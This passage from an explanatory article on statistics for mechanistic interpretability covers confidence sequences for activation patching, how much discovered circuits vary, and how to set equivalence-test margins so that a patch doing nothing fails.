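She then computes a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size. With 95% probability, *all* of them contain θ, so she can check the results as often as she likes and stop at any time. The simplest construction divides the permitted 5% error among all possible sample sizes, which makes the intervals wider than those for a fixed sample size. After 1,000 interventions, the half-width is 0.095 instead of 0.043.

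A second construction narrows faster when the scores vary little. For each candidate value m of the average, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m:

capital after n scores = product of (1 + λₜ(Yₜ − m)), for t = 1 to n,

where she chooses the stake λₜ before seeing Yₜ. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the probability that her capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore rule out every m for which it does.

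Asiaee applied both methods to patches that copy attention heads' activations from a clean run into a corrupted run, in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. The score was normalised recovery, clipped to the range 0 to 1.

| Heads patched | Average recovery | Samples to certify 0.90, simple method | Samples to certify 0.90, betting | Samples to certify 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
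| 3 | 0.964 | More than 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

Certified Interventional Fidelity certifies only the chosen average. It certified a recovery of at least 0.95 for both a set of three heads and a set of thirteen, so the certificate cannot show which set is the circuit. The three heads act late in the model, so patching them alone can restore the answer, as in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example. Asiaee acknowledges that the method estimates a quantity reliably but does not show that the quantity captures the causal structure of interest. The cut-off at 1 also makes overshooting look like full recovery. The four invented recoveries from earlier would average 0.69 on this score, compared with 0.375 on the bounded score.

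The certificate also depends on the declared interventions. In another experiment, Asiaee reduced a layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits from 512 units to 256 and compared the original and reduced networks under matching swaps. Each of the 256 units took its value from another image with probability p.

| How the layer was reduced | Agreement, p = 0.1 | Agreement, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
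| Remove the units that vary least | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units with learned linear maps | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Remove random units | 0.954 | 0.521 |

All three reductions reach a certified agreement of 0.90 when about 26 units are swapped, but none does when about 128 are swapped. Even removing units at random passes the milder test. Neither value of p is correct in general, and Asiaee recommends reporting several. At p = 0.5, the choice of score also mattered. In one comparison, agreement on the answer gave 0.674 and a score based on KL divergence gave 0.578.

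### How much the estimates vary

A confidence interval for a finished circuit treats that circuit as fixed. But the researcher found the circuit using a particular set of prompts, and another set might have produced a different one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary in this way and how much the patching scores used to find them vary.

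Patching individual connections in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, without approximations, gave effects whose standard deviation across prompts was often close to half of their mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. This variation affects how many prompts an equivalence test needs. To estimate a connection's average effect to within 10% with a 90% interval, a researcher needs about 68 prompts if the standard deviation is half of the mean, and about 271 if it equals the mean.

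Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole circuit search on altered data, using three language models and up to three tasks. They used the Jaccard index to measure how much the resulting circuits overlapped. This index is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also measured how often a circuit's answer differed from the model's.

| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Share of connections in common, if circuits are equally large | Average disagreement with the model |
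|---|---|---|---|
| Resample the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 72% | 44% |
| Generate new datasets | 0.790 | 88% | 30% |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.799 | 89% | 15% |

Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than generating new ones did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than individual connections are to sampling noise. However, new datasets also contain sampling noise, so this cannot fully explain the difference. The paraphrase row is also not directly comparable with the others because it omits subject–verb agreement, a task on which one model's circuits disagreed with that model on about three-quarters of inputs.

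The settings of the search mattered even more. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven versions of the search produced seven circuits for the greater-than task. Six of them disagreed with the model on 19% or 20% of inputs, so an equivalence test on the answers could not have distinguished them. Yet the Jaccard index between these circuits and the most central of the seven was as low as 0.086.

To include this variation, a researcher can resample the prompts, repeat the search each time, and test the resulting circuits on new prompts. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much the circuits and their errors vary across resamples. Their evidence comes mainly from EAP and its variants, and they measured exact patching effects for only one model and task.

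### Measuring the reference's own noise

An equivalence test can't confirm that a difference is exactly zero, only that it is smaller than a chosen margin, so the result depends on that margin. In medicine, the margin can come from what patients notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 100 mm pain scale, on which patients with back pain start to feel "slightly better" at a change of 9 mm. Logits and KL divergence have no such natural threshold.

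Researchers can instead derive the margin from variation they already regard as harmless. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) does something similar when it compares two kinds of probe (small models trained to read information from activations). It uses TOST on ten models with a margin of 0.03, twice the 0.015 tolerance the researchers had measured in their data.

For patching, the corresponding measurement is how much the reference run changes when the researcher paraphrases its prompt. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show how large this noise can be, although they study prompt edits and not patching. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of 919 medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and on 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead, so the data gave no reason to think the model was especially sensitive to gender.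 In a second dataset, only 5 of 120 tests found that changing gender or style had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing.

The rewording has to change about as much of the text as the edit that separates the base and source prompts. Yang and colleagues found that, on one kind of medical question, answer changes rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens altered by the paraphrase rose from 5% to 60%. A careless paraphrase can also change the meaning. This makes their tests more conservative, because a real effect becomes harder to detect, but in an equivalence test it widens the margin and makes it easier for a bad patch to pass.

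An insensitive score causes a similar problem. Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in short biographies and asked Qwen3-32B whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, yet the swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. A test on answers with a margin of one percentage point could miss a systematic shift that a test on probabilities would detect.

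### A patch that does nothing must fail

Noise sets a sensible size for the margin, but the margin may still be too wide for the experiment. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, propose a check for this. Their subject is not patching but the use of language models to simulate human participants in experiments. A simulation passes if its effect is equivalent to the human effect within a margin. They ask what would happen to a "simulation" that always predicts an effect of zero. It passes whenever

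|human effect| + 1.645 × standard error of the human effect < δ.

Everything in this formula is known before the simulation runs. In a collection of 70 survey experiments, GPT-4's predictions passed on 58 of 156 comparisons, but the constant prediction of zero also passed on 42 of those. The other 16 passes are more informative, since a simulation with the same noise but no real response would produce only 1.58 such passes on average.

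In a transfer test, the unpatched base run replaces the constant zero as the case that should fail. If the base and reference runs differ by 0.3 logits on average, with a standard error of 0.08, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the difference is 0.43. With a margin of 0.5, a patch that does nothing would pass. In a preservation test, the run that should fail is again the one in which the researcher replaces everything, including the circuit.

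The useless patch must fail because the gap between base and reference is larger than the margin. Shao and colleagues point out that the constant prediction of zero can fail just because the human data are imprecise. A researcher should therefore check that the whole interval for the gap lies outside the margin.

These invented KL divergences from the reference run, in nats, combine the two requirements:

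| Run | Mean divergence | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference with a reworded prompt | 0.10 | | Sets the margin at 0.10 |
| Patch A | 0.06 | 0.04 to 0.08 | Equivalent |
| Patch B | 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.12 | Not shown |
| Base run without a patch | 1.40 | 1.20 to 1.60 | Clearly fails |

The researcher has shown only that patch A is equivalent on average. To support a claim about single examples, the researcher would also compare a high percentile of the divergences, using the bounds described earlier.

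Sometimes no margin meets both requirements. Suppose the base prompts are the medical questions and the source prompts are their gender-swapped versions. A patch that did nothing would disagree with the source run on 14.9% of questions, while rewording alone changes the answers to 14.1%. The effect to be transferred is barely larger than the noise, so the researcher would need prompts with a larger contrast.

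She also has to set the margin before seeing the results. For the survey experiments, Shao and colleagues calculated the effect of choosing a separate margin for each comparison after reading the predictions. The expected number of comparisons on which a simulation with no real response would appear to beat the constant zero rose from 1.58 to 48.9.
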